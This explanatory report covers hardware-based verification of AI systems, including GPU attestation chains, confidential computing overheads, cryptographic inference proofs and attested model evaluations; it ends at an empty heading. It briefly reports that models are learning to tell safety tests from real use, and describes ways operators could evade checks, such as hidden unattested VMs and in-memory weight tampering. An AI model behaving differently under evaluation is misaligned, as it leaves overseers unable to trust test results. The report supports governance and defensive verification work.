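# Hardware-based verification of AI systems and the feasibility of verifying model behaviour in silicon

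## What a hardware verification claim says

Hardware-based verification of AI systems uses features built into computer chips to give outsiders evidence about which machine runs an AI system, which software and model the machine loaded, and what it computed. These features include secret keys, isolated regions of memory, counters and dedicated circuits. They could let a customer, a regulator or a foreign government check a claim about the system without taking the operator's word for it and, ideally, without seeing the operator's secrets. Some of this technology is in daily commercial use, but much of it exists only as prototypes and proposals.

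A data-centre operator might tell a regulator that it serves only the model the regulator has approved, and that a safety filter screens every request and reply. The regulator cannot verify these claims by reading the replies. A provider could send requests to a cheaper model (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026), and the answers would still look competent.

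### The hardware and the cryptography

Most of the chips in question are accelerators, which are built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Examples are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A neural network's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets the weights, and inference applies the finished weights to an input. Language models run inference on tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

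A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, typically 256 bits. The slightest change to the file gives a different string, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same one. A regulator who keeps the hash of an approved model can therefore recognise that model later without keeping a copy of its weights. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the secret key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key made the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. The public key alone does not identify its owner, so somebody the checker already trusts has to sign a certificate linking the two.

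Every later security check on a chip relies on the root of trust, a small part of the chip that holds a fused secret key. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each chip has a unique secret key, that key certifies the keys the chip signs with, and a chain of certificates leads back to the manufacturer. Without the chain, a checker can confirm that a key made the signature, but not that the key belongs to a chip from that manufacturer.

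As the machine starts, the hardware hashes the code, configuration or data it loads and records the hashes, which engineers call measurements. An attestation is a report of measurements signed with a certified key. Many processors also support a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator and that can attest to what it loaded. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

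### Checking the chip and checking with the chip

Chip engineers use "verification" differently, to mean checking, usually before manufacture, that a circuit design meets its specification. Evertiq's *Siemens accelerates AI chip verification with Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that Siemens and Nvidia used reprogrammable hardware to run a design through tens of trillions of clock cycles in a few days, before the first real chip existed.

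Engineers also check designs for sabotage. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) reports that University of Florida researchers hid a malicious circuit in a small building block of encryption hardware. When the circuit receives a specific three-byte sequence, it leaks the secret key bit by bit through a status light. The researchers' tool then exposed the circuit. It counted the memory elements and found several that the block didn't need, simulated the design with the trigger sequence and detected the leak, and formally proved that the design could release data it should keep private. Because the researchers planted the circuit themselves, the test doesn't show how often the tool would find one planted by someone else.

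Hardware-based verification of AI uses a chip as the measuring instrument, so its results depend on the soundness of the chip's design, which is what design verification tests. If a hidden circuit leaks a chip's signing key, for example, whoever collects the key can sign false reports in that chip's name.

### The parts of a claim

Any verification claim has a prover, who makes it, and a verifier, who checks it without trusting the prover. It also has a statement precise enough to be true or false, evidence for that statement, and an assumption about what an adversary, whether a cheating prover or an intruder, can do. This assumption is easy to leave out, but it matters because evidence that would convince a verifier facing one adversary may be worthless against another.

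*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that states under an agreement may have to be prover and verifier at once, each demonstrating its own compliance while checking the other's. *RFC 9334*, a reference vocabulary for remote attestation, separates the party that appraises the evidence from the "relying party" that acts on the result. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that attestations have no effect on security if they go into a log nobody reads. For the result to matter, the verifier needs something to grant or withhold.

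Customers want evidence that they are getting the model they pay for. The Institute for Progress (IFP) compares today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when sellers knew how worn a car was and buyers stayed away for fear of getting a bad one. Model owners who run their weights on rented machines want assurance before they hand the weights over, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents tools meant to protect both the weights and users' data. Regulators want to know that the model in service is the one they approved. States considering limits on AI want to know that their rivals are keeping to them, because one-sided restraint could leave a state at a strategic disadvantage, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

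The adversaries differ more than the questions do. A customer's main concern is a dishonest cloud operator that controls the machine's ordinary software and wants to cut corners for profit. Anyone may face an intruder who has got into the servers. A government may compel a cloud provider to install compromised software, in which case the customer learns nothing useful from an unexplained hash, according to the Trusted Computing Group. The strongest adversary is a state that owns the building. It can open the servers and use its intelligence service, and it may have leverage over the chip maker. Commercial products do not promise to withstand such an adversary. NVIDIA's paper on its H100 accelerator, quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. FAR.AI, a research organisation that co-hosted the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), concludes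 in its account of the event that attestations from trusted hardware inside an adversary's data centre are unlikely to be enough on their own against a state. The same signed report can therefore be good evidence for a bank renting a chatbot but poor evidence for a treaty partner.

### Five kinds of statement

The operator's promise contains several claims, each needing different evidence. The table lists them in order of increasing difficulty.

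| Claim | General form | The operator's version |
|---|---|---|
| Genuineness | This is a genuine chip of type T | Our servers use real accelerators of the type we declared |
| Loading | It loaded software S and weights W | They loaded the approved weights and the serving program that contains the filter |
| Computation | It performed computation C | This reply came from running the approved weights on this request, and the filter passed it |
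| Score | Model W scored s on test E | The approved model stayed under the agreed limit on the regulator's hazard test |
| Behaviour | Model W will not do X | The service will not help anyone build a biological weapon |

**Genuineness.** The evidence that a chip is genuine is a fresh signature from a key that the chip maker has certified. Devices in data centres already offer this. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* gives the example of showing a third party that a device is a real NVIDIA chip with the latest security updates. The check catches counterfeits and, if the report includes a serial number, can also tie a workload to the machine the customer was promised. It depends entirely on the maker keeping its keys secure because, as Gloria Z notes, anyone able to certify a chip key could produce valid reports without having a chip. A regulator would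 still need to know which model is running, since a genuine accelerator will run an unapproved model just as well as an approved one.

**Loading.** The verifier needs signed measurements of the software and the weights, plus reference values to compare them with. The weights are simple to check because the regulator recorded their hash when it approved the model. The software is harder because a matching hash identifies the serving program but doesn't show what it does. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit. Someone has to read the source code, confirm that no path bypasses the filter, and confirm that this code produces the program with that hash. The measurements must also cover any setting that switches the filter off.

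Even then, the evidence covers only what the machine loaded, and memory can change afterwards. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the security firm Eclypsium showed in October 2026 that an attacker with access to an auxiliary chip in the server could alter a model's weights in memory. One tampered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack works only if certain protections are off, and an NVIDIA spokesperson said that strong memory protection blocks it. But a hash taken at loading would not reveal such a change, so it cannot prove what the machine went on to compute.

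**Computation.** The prover has to show that *y* = *f*(*W*, *x*), where *f* is the model's procedure, *x* is the request, *y* is the reply and *W* is a set of weights that matches a published fingerprint. A trusted party can repeat the calculation, or the prover can supply a cryptographic proof. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that attaches to a model's reply a short proof that it came from the fingerprinted weights, without revealing them. It does not rely on a chip maker's keys. Help Net Security reports that, for a 400-billion-parameter model, the prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, and checking a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that proving takes about 70 to 95 times the GPU time of processing the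 same text normally. It also lists support for regulators who allow only approved models among the uses Anthropic has in mind.

What such a proof covers depends on the details of *C*. FlashProve works on a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies produced by ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token, even though nobody had swapped the model. The customer must also get the fingerprint from a source other than the service under suspicion and check that the proof covers the whole reply. In the operator's case, the filter is a separate program, so proving that the approved weights produced a reply does not prove that the filter was run on it.

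The checks described so far cannot establish the word "only", because they cover just the machines and replies that the operator chose to put forward. Gloria Z describes how an operator could exploit this by attesting to one CVM with the approved model and the filter, then starting a second on the same machine with neither. The two are isolated from each other, so neither can report on the other. A customer who insists on a proof with every reply is protected from substitution in those replies, but someone who wants the unapproved model will not ask for one. The hidden share does not have to be large. On Gloria Z's rough figures, 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 100 days to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking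 declared uses of computing power and ruling out undeclared ones as separate tasks. The second requires an account of all the chips, which honest reports about some of them cannot provide.

**Score.** The regulator approved the model because of a test result, and regulators have had to take such results on trust. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing that trust with a proof that a model with a given fingerprint produced given outputs on a given set of questions. Proofs of single replies are not enough, because the prover could leave out the questions that went badly. The evidence has to show that the whole test was fixed in advance, and it has to cover every question and the marking.

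The time needed to prove a test result is less of an obstacle than one might expect. At FlashProve's published speeds, one H100 would take a little over two and a half hours to prove a test of 1,000 questions at 1,024 tokens each, and the verifier would take a little under five hours to check it, with the questions handled one after another. The prototype cannot go beyond 1,024 tokens, which rules out the long, many-step tasks in some of the more worrying tests. A proven score is useful to the regulator because matching fingerprints in the test result and the serving machine's attestation show that the machine loaded the model that was tested.

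A test score covers only the questions in the test, but a claim about behaviour, such as "the model will not do X", covers every possible input. There are too many inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power 5,120 possible prompts exactly 1,024 tokens long. Inferring behaviour from a score therefore requires a reason to think that the model behaves the same way on untested inputs, and the reasons available are weak. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk. One cause is that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use, as Fattahi (2026) notes in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the report. Cryptography can make a score impossible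 to forge, but it cannot show that the model will behave the same way outside the test.

The operator's filter partly addresses these problems. Hardware can in principle support the claim that every reply went through filter *F*, because that claim is about loading and computation. But the claim that *F* stops every dangerous reply is again a claim about behaviour, in this case the filter's.

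## How an AI accelerator attests to what it is running

A chain of checks provides evidence that an accelerator is genuine and that the machine around it loaded the declared software. The checks start when the chip powers on and, if they all pass, end when someone releases a decryption key. NVIDIA publishes overviews of the process but keeps most of its firmware closed, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process for the H100, a Hopper-generation accelerator. They intercepted messages between the driver and the chip, modified the open-source parts of the driver to trace its steps, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

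According to an NVIDIA talk, one of the GPU's security processors handles attestation, but according to the patents, a different one does. Gu and colleagues could not determine which account is current. They point out that the difference doesn't affect security, since a verifier has to trust both processors.

### From power-on to a signed report

During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for the matching public key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the secret key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host machine.

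When the GPU powers on, it first runs code from a boot ROM, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. This code checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of a small security processor. On some boards, a separate controller chip also checks this firmware. The security processor then checks the first piece of firmware for the processor that manages the rest of the GPU, and that piece checks the main firmware before starting it. The driver places these files in ordinary memory, where the machine's operator could alter them, but an altered file fails its signature check and does not run.

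Signature checks keep out firmware that NVIDIA never signed, but an outsider cannot learn from them which signed version is running, and an older version may have a flaw that a newer one fixes. The GPU therefore also measures its firmware by hashing it. It combines some of these hashes with its fused secret to derive a second pair of keys, the attestation key, so a GPU that starts with different firmware derives a different key. The GPU then uses its fused identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

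The driver and the GPU next carry out a key exchange, which gives them a shared secret even if somebody reads every message between them. On the H100 they derive 44 keys from that secret, each for a particular kind of traffic in a particular direction. The GPU also raises a firewall against the host, whose operator can normally read and change the GPU's memory and its control registers, the small stores that hold its settings. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads that returned a value other than zero or an error code fell from 7.94% with confidential mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, with it on. NVIDIA does not document all of these positions, and the researchers have asked it why they need to stay open.

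The signature on a GPU's report proves which GPU made it, but not when, so a dishonest operator could save a good report, change the machine's configuration and present the saved copy later. To prevent this, remote attestation usually relies on a fresh challenge, a random number that the verifier picks and sends with its request. The verifier accepts only a report whose signature covers that number, so it rejects a saved report because it contains a different number.

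The H100's report can hold 64 measurements, each a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key.

### Checking the report

The verifier starts with the certificates. The H100's chain has five, leading from the attestation key through the GPU's fused identity key and two intermediate certificates to NVIDIA's self-signed root certificate. The GPU supplies the first two and the driver supplies the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root that makes every certificate below it appear valid, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy. It then verifies each signature in the chain and uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

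If the chain is valid, the verifier checks the signature on the report. It then reads the driver and firmware identifiers, downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for those versions, and compares them one by one with the hashes measured on the GPU. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, can run only after this switch.

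NVIDIA is involved in nearly every step of attestation. It makes the chip, certifies its key, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. If the GPU's measurements match the reference values, the GPU started with firmware NVIDIA released, but outsiders cannot read most of that firmware to check what it does. This dependence on NVIDIA matters most to a government that suspects that a rival has influence over the company.

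### Combining the CPU's report with the GPU's

A GPU's report covers only the GPU. The program that sends work to the GPU runs on a CPU, and for NVIDIA's confidential mode it must run inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM) protected by Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The CPU measures the CVM's software at launch and signs its own report, with a certificate chain that leads to Intel or AMD.

NVIDIA's remote attestation service takes the two reports as one bundle and compares both with reference values. A verifier can also run inside the CVM and check the GPU from there, as Gu and colleagues describe. In both cases, trusting the GPU's report depends on the CPU's report, because software in the CVM collects the GPU's report and holds the keys for talking to the GPU. If the operator could replace that software, the replacement could fetch a valid report from a genuine GPU and then send the user's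 data to another device. The verifier uses the hash in the CPU's report to check that the CVM started with the expected software. Because the GPU relies on the CVM in this way, a successful attack on the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection, even if nobody has touched the GPU.

The model's owner stores the weights on the rented machine in encrypted form. Once both reports pass, the owner sends the decryption key to the CVM, which decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPU. If either report fails, the owner keeps the key and the operator cannot read the weights.

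At this point the verifier knows that a genuine GPU, whose certificates NVIDIA has not revoked, started in confidential mode with firmware on NVIDIA's list. It also knows that a genuine Intel or AMD processor launched a confidential virtual machine (CVM) with a particular hash. It does not yet know which model is running, because the GPU's measurements cover only firmware and configuration, and the weights are loaded later as data. The owner has some indirect assurance, since it gave the key only to a CVM whose software it recognises. A regulator without the key learns nothing about the weights from these reports unless the CVM's measured software also hashes the weights and reports the result.

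Commercial services for private inference use the same sequence to protect the user's prompt. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The device encrypts each request so that only servers that attest to running software Apple has published can read it. Apple built the service on its own chips, so it certifies the hardware used to check its own conduct. Outsiders can inspect the published code, but they still depend on Apple's word that the signing keys are only in real, unmodified servers. Google is in the same position with the TPUs in its own data centres.

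### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Researchers proposed trusted execution on GPUs well before any commercial GPU offered it. Gu and colleagues recount that Graviton, a 2018 design, required changes to the GPU's command processor, and that its inventors could only emulate it because NVIDIA's hardware was closed to them. NVIDIA added protections gradually, starting with firmware authentication in its Volta chips. It lists the on-chip root of trust and measured boot as new in Hopper, which was the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode.

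| Generation and mode | What one tenant receives | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | One GPU | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | All eight GPUs in a server and their four switches | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell, multiple GPUs | 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs of a server | Encrypted |
| Rubin, NVL72 rack | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Inside one protected domain, according to NVIDIA |

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Hopper had no good way to protect that traffic, so NVIDIA introduced Protected PCIe, which gives one tenant the whole eight-GPU server. It encrypts data between the processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink data unencrypted, relying on the absence of other tenants on the same links. Someone able to tap the links or switches could read or change that data.

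Blackwell closed this hole with encryption circuits for NVLink, though not immediately. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list confidential mode on the B200, a Blackwell accelerator, for only one GPU at a time. By May 2026, Yin and Wang (2026) had reported tests of confidential tenants with several GPUs on the newer B300, in *The Serialized Bridge*. A reply in the developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* predicted no loss of performance, because the new circuits would work at nearly the full speed of the link. But Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that on four B200s, direct copies between GPUs lost 11–18% of their bandwidth and the delay for a very small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

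On both Hopper and Blackwell, the GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, so the driver encrypts data bound for the GPU and copies it to a shared area that the host can see, often called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it. Each message carries an authentication tag that exposes any alteration, and a counter in the encryption makes a repeated message fail its check. Gu and colleagues found that the host could still read much of the bookkeeping around the encrypted commands in the shared area.

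A newer set of standards, TDISP and IDE, would let the GPU exchange data directly with the CVM over an encrypted link. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed this as an option for Blackwell, given a compatible processor and supporting software. But Gu and colleagues note that both generations still relied on bounce buffers as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. The Linux kernel gained its first support for the encrypted link only in February 2026.

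The published accounts contradict each other on whether Blackwell encrypts the memory inside the GPU's own package. Asad and Grunseid write that weights and data remain encrypted there. Yin and Wang write that a firewall blocks access to this memory but its contents are not encrypted. Neither team tested this. Asad and Grunseid took the security guarantees as given, and Yin and Wang relied on Gu and colleagues, who examined an H100 rather than a Blackwell GPU.

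NVIDIA's documents suggest that a firewall, rather than encryption, protects the memory inside the GPU package, but they don't settle the question. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on every path into and out of the GPU, with data decrypted as it enters protected memory, and they say confidential mode does not defend against sophisticated physical attacks. They never plainly claim that the memory inside the package is encrypted. One passage mentions keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could describe either the stored data or the traffic. It is safer for a verifier to assume that a B200 or B300 holds the weights unencrypted behind a firewall, and that they stay secret only if nobody can open the package and probe it while the chip is running.

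With Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA extends the protected area to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them, and says it runs at nearly the speed of an unprotected rack. These are NVIDIA's claims, and the independent measurements so far cover only Hopper and Blackwell.

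### The switches that a B300 tenant cannot check

A server with eight B300s has two switch chips, called NVSwitches, that carry the NVLink traffic. Before a tenant's CVM starts, a host program called Fabric Manager configures the switches so that each tenant's GPUs can reach one another but not those of other tenants. It offers 15 predefined partitions: the whole server, two halves, four pairs and eight single GPUs. A cloud company can therefore put several confidential tenants on one server, whereas Protected PCIe would reserve the whole server for one tenant.

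Yin and Wang ran two tenants at the same time, with two GPUs each. Each tenant saw only its own pair, and data moved between the GPUs in a pair at 510 gigabytes a second. They also started two four-GPU tenants together. The GPUs in both passed attestation, but a software problem kept the tenants from running a computation. A different fault prevented a full test with all eight GPUs.

The isolation in these tests depended on the host configuring the switches honestly, which a tenant cannot confirm. The tenant can verify the CVM, the GPUs and their confidential mode, and can read a status report on the health of its links. But no attestation covers the Fabric Manager program, its settings, or the switch routing tables that determine where NVLink traffic goes. A tenant with a single B300 and no NVLink does not depend on the host in this way.

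How much this gap matters depends on what is being verified. NVLink encryption should keep the contents of misdirected traffic unreadable, so a customer who mainly wants secrecy still has considerable protection. Someone checking a limit on large training runs needs to know how many chips are working together, which requires evidence of how they are connected. Reports from eight GPUs show that all eight are genuine, but not how the operator has connected them. Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can itself attest, and signing the routing tables. These measures will be needed even more in a 72-GPU rack, where far more of the system's security depends on the links.

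### What confidential mode costs

Attestation normally happens once, when the workload starts, and NVIDIA says it adds no delay to individual requests. The continuing overhead comes from confidential mode, which must stay on for the report to remain meaningful. Without the firewall that this mode provides, the operator could alter the GPU's memory as soon as the check was over.

Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown from confidential mode on one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They ran each workload on the same GPUs and disks, changing only whether confidential mode was on. Their main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, with 1,024 input tokens, 2,048 output tokens and 32 concurrent requests. Confidential mode reduced median throughput across five runs by 1.5% on four GPUs and by about 3% on eight. They had patched the serving software for confidential mode.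 Without the patches, a small model on a single GPU lost 34–39% of its throughput.

Yin and Wang found a performance loss of 13–27% when serving several models on a B300. The delay arises on the encrypted path between the processor and the GPU, where one program's transfers fell from about 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. The arithmetic was clearly not the cause, since the same chip multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed and matrix multiplication makes up most of a neural network's work.

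Serving a language model involves many small exchanges between the processor and the GPU. For each new token, the processor sends instructions and a little data, and the GPU sends back the token it has chosen. Serving software normally hides the delay by preparing the next step while the last result is still on its way. In confidential mode, the transfers have to queue, and a copy that should run in the background blocks the program that requested it, so the GPU ends up waiting. A test in which requests arrived at a fixed, modest rate lost only 1.1%, because the path between the processor and the GPU was idle most of the time.

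Much of this loss therefore comes from software. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, confidential mode cut throughput from 4,522 to 3,550 tokens a second. Switching off the overlapping of steps, which takes a single setting, raised confidential-mode throughput to 4,104. With the same setting and confidential mode off, throughput was 4,153, about 1% higher, so most of the remaining shortfall from 4,522 came from losing the overlap. The patched software in the B200 study restores the overlap by moving the waiting to a separate thread, which accounts for most of the difference between the two studies' headline figures.

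The two studies disagree about which exchanges cause the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to the commands. Each one took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and roughly 185 of them per token step would add 2.2 milliseconds, close to the 2.28 they observed. Yin and Wang studied the same serving program, vLLM, but ruled out the time taken to launch work on the GPU. They traced 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds of slowdown to 1,138 small copies, each of which took 44 times as long as usual. The two tests used different models and very different loads (8 requests at once against 128), so each explanation may be right for its own case. Both suggest crossing the path less often.

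| Test | Design | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| B200, serving on 4 or 8 GPUs, patched software (Asad and Grunseid) | Medians of five runs with the mode on and five with it off | 1.5% on four GPUs, about 3% on eight |
| B200, serving on one GPU, software as shipped (Asad and Grunseid) | Paired runs | 34–39% |
| B200, training on 8 GPUs (Asad and Grunseid) | Paired runs | About 10–13%, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |
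| B300, serving, mostly default settings (Yin and Wang) | Single runs | 13–27% |
| B300, serving, patched software (NVIDIA) | 14 combinations of load and prompt length | 1.0–7.5% |

Even with well-configured serving, the performance loss reached 14% on eight B200s when replies were only 256 tokens long. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data over NVLink while reading a prompt, and this overhead takes up a larger share of the total time when the reply is short. Losses varied similarly in NVIDIA's own test. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, but the average loss across its 14 settings is nearly 4%.

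Training matters more for any agreement that limits AI development, and software cannot remove its overhead. The GPUs must constantly share intermediate results, and Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole 10–13% overhead to encrypting that traffic. Their figure also comes from a single server. The largest models train on thousands of GPUs across many servers. GPUs usually send data straight to the network, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data must take the slow encrypted path through the processors at both ends. Neither study measured the resulting slowdown.

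All three sources have a commercial interest in reporting small losses. Yin and Wang work for Phala and Asad and Grunseid for Confidential.ai, both confidential-computing firms, and NVIDIA sells the chips. That interest makes Yin and Wang's unflattering numbers for default settings somewhat more believable. But they had the B300 for a limited time and mostly ran each test once, so the difference between 13% and 15% in their results means little. The large effects are easier to trust because both teams found them independently and the same kind of fix worked for both.

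The relative overhead may grow as chips get faster. The same workload that lost about 10% of its performance on the RTX PRO 6000, another Blackwell GPU, lost about 26% on the much faster B300, because the B300 finished its share of the work sooner but the encrypted path was no faster. Direct encrypted links would reduce this overhead once processors, GPUs and operating systems all support them.

Confidential mode also switches off the GPU's performance counters, which record how busy its parts are, because an intruder could use them to infer what a tenant is computing. This means an inspector can't use the counters to estimate the size of a training run. NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps the encryption and turns the counters back on, but an intruder could then use them as well.

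## Attested claims about a model's weights, tests and logs

A program inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide evidence of a model's weights, which the reports that the processor and GPU sign at start-up do not identify. The program hashes the weights as it loads them, runs a test on them, and has the hardware sign a message containing the hash and the test result. The hardware's report also includes the program's hash, so a verifier who knows what the program does has good reason to believe the message.

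Property attestation is researchers' term for a signed statement that a program ran a specified measurement or test on a model with a given hash and got a given result. The regulator in the opening example would need such a statement for the hazard test.

### Small models inside an enclave

Developers often publish model cards, short documents that give a model's accuracy, training data and limitations. Readers normally have to take them on trust. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses trusted hardware to make the entries checkable. Its prototype runs on Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that isolates part of a single program (an enclave) instead of a whole virtual machine.

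To attest a model's accuracy, the enclave first reads the model and the test questions, hashing each file as it copies it into protected memory. A Python script called the measurer then works from that copy, so the operator has no chance to swap a file between the hashing and the test. For a model *M* and a test set *D* of *N* questions, the script computes

*a* = (number of questions in *D* that *M* answers correctly) / *N*

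and the enclave obtains a signature that binds together the hash of *M*, the hash of *D* and the score *a*. The signed report also contains a hash of the enclave's code.

The verifier needs the enclave's hash because an enclave whose script always printed 99% would get an equally valid signature. Somebody has to read each enclave's script and certify what it measures. Laminator's verifier keeps a list that links the hash of each certified enclave to the claims it may attest to, and rejects any other claim.

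Duddu and colleagues defined statements about the mix of groups in a training set, the data and settings that produced a model, its accuracy, its fairness between groups, its robustness to deliberately altered inputs, and the origin of a single output. A verifier can combine statements that share a hash. For example, if one statement shows that a model produced a certain output and another shows that the same model scored 85% on a recognised test, the customer knows that the output came from a model with that score.

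They timed four of these statements on models with between 12,000 and 15 million parameters, which predicted people's income, estimated age from photographs, or classified film reviews. Hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the time for training and accuracy tests, and about 2% for statistics on a dataset. The overhead was far higher for single outputs, reaching almost 4,000% for the smallest model, which took 0.75 milliseconds to produce an output that took about 29 milliseconds to attest. The enclave can avoid most of this overhead by creating a signing key, having the hardware attest to that key once, and signing later outputs with it. With this method, the published timings give an overhead of 17–117%.

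All these figures compare work in an enclave with and without attestation, so they leave out the slowdown from SGX itself. The prototype ran entirely on an ordinary processor, and training the larger film-review model, which has only about 2 million parameters, took 59 hours.

### Language models on an H100

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, extended the method to language models. It used a CVM protected by Intel TDX and attached to an NVIDIA H100, and included the GPU's attestation in the evidence.

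Large datasets required a new kind of hash that doesn't depend on the order of the records. These datasets often don't fit in protected memory, so the training program reads records from disk as it needs them, usually in random order. The operator controls the disk and could change a record after the program had hashed the dataset, so the program has to hash each record when it uses it. With an ordinary running hash, the same dataset would give a different result each time the order changed.

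The researchers used a multiset hash, which turns each record into a very large number and multiplies the numbers together:

*H*(*D*) = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*), modulo a 2,048-bit prime

Here *d*₁ is the first record, *d*₂ the next, and so on. The product is the same whatever order the hashes are multiplied in. But each record's position goes into its hash, so an operator who supplies record 12 when the program asks for record 7 changes the product. The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. For partial reads, the researchers suggest a tree of hashes, which takes longer to look up.

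A request to the CVM contains the name of an operation, a challenge, and either the inputs or their location. The CVM runs the operation and puts the operation's name, the challenge, and the hashes of the inputs and outputs in the part of the TDX report reserved for a program's own data. For a test, the inputs are the model, the test set and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the output is the score. The verifier needs to recognise the hashes but does not need to see the model or the test.

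The framework covers ten operations, including preparing a dataset, training, fine-tuning, compressing a model, testing it, and answering a single question or running a whole chat session. The table gives average times for some of them. "On disk" means the program used the multiset hash.

| Operation | Without attestation | With attestation | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics on a text dataset, on disk | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
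| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters), on disk | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, on disk | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Multiple-choice test of Llama 3.1 8B, on disk | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| The same test, in memory | 7.7 min | 7.9 min | 2.6% |
| 50 chat questions to Llama 3.1 8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| One question to Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations. Their percentages are lower than the table's mainly because they divide the extra time by the total time, instead of by the time without attestation. As with Laminator, the baseline is a machine already in confidential mode, so this overhead adds to the slowdowns that mode causes.

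Signing adds only about a second, and hashing accounts for nearly all the other added time. When Llama answered one question, hashing its 15 gigabytes of weights took 27 of the 29 extra seconds. In the chat sessions, the weights were hashed only once for all 50 questions. At the same hashing speed, a model with 400 billion 16-bit parameters would take about 24 minutes, although a serious deployment would hash many pieces in parallel.

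The researchers also used an automated prover to check that an operator who controls the host, disk and network cannot forge or replay a statement. The proof covers the messages between the parties and assumes that TDX and the H100 work as advertised. It treats the CVM and GPU as one trusted unit and excludes physical attacks and leaks through timing or power use.

The evidence on testing is more useful to a regulator than the evidence on training. An 8-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, but testing a large one takes the same steps. The researchers trained only GPT-2 from scratch, on one GPU. The largest models need training across many machines, which the researchers leave to future work.

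Neither framework checks that the measuring code is correct. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differentially private training, a method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. An attestation can confirm that the developer ran code for this method, but if the code has a bug, the privacy guarantee will be false even though the signature is valid.

### What the hash leaves out

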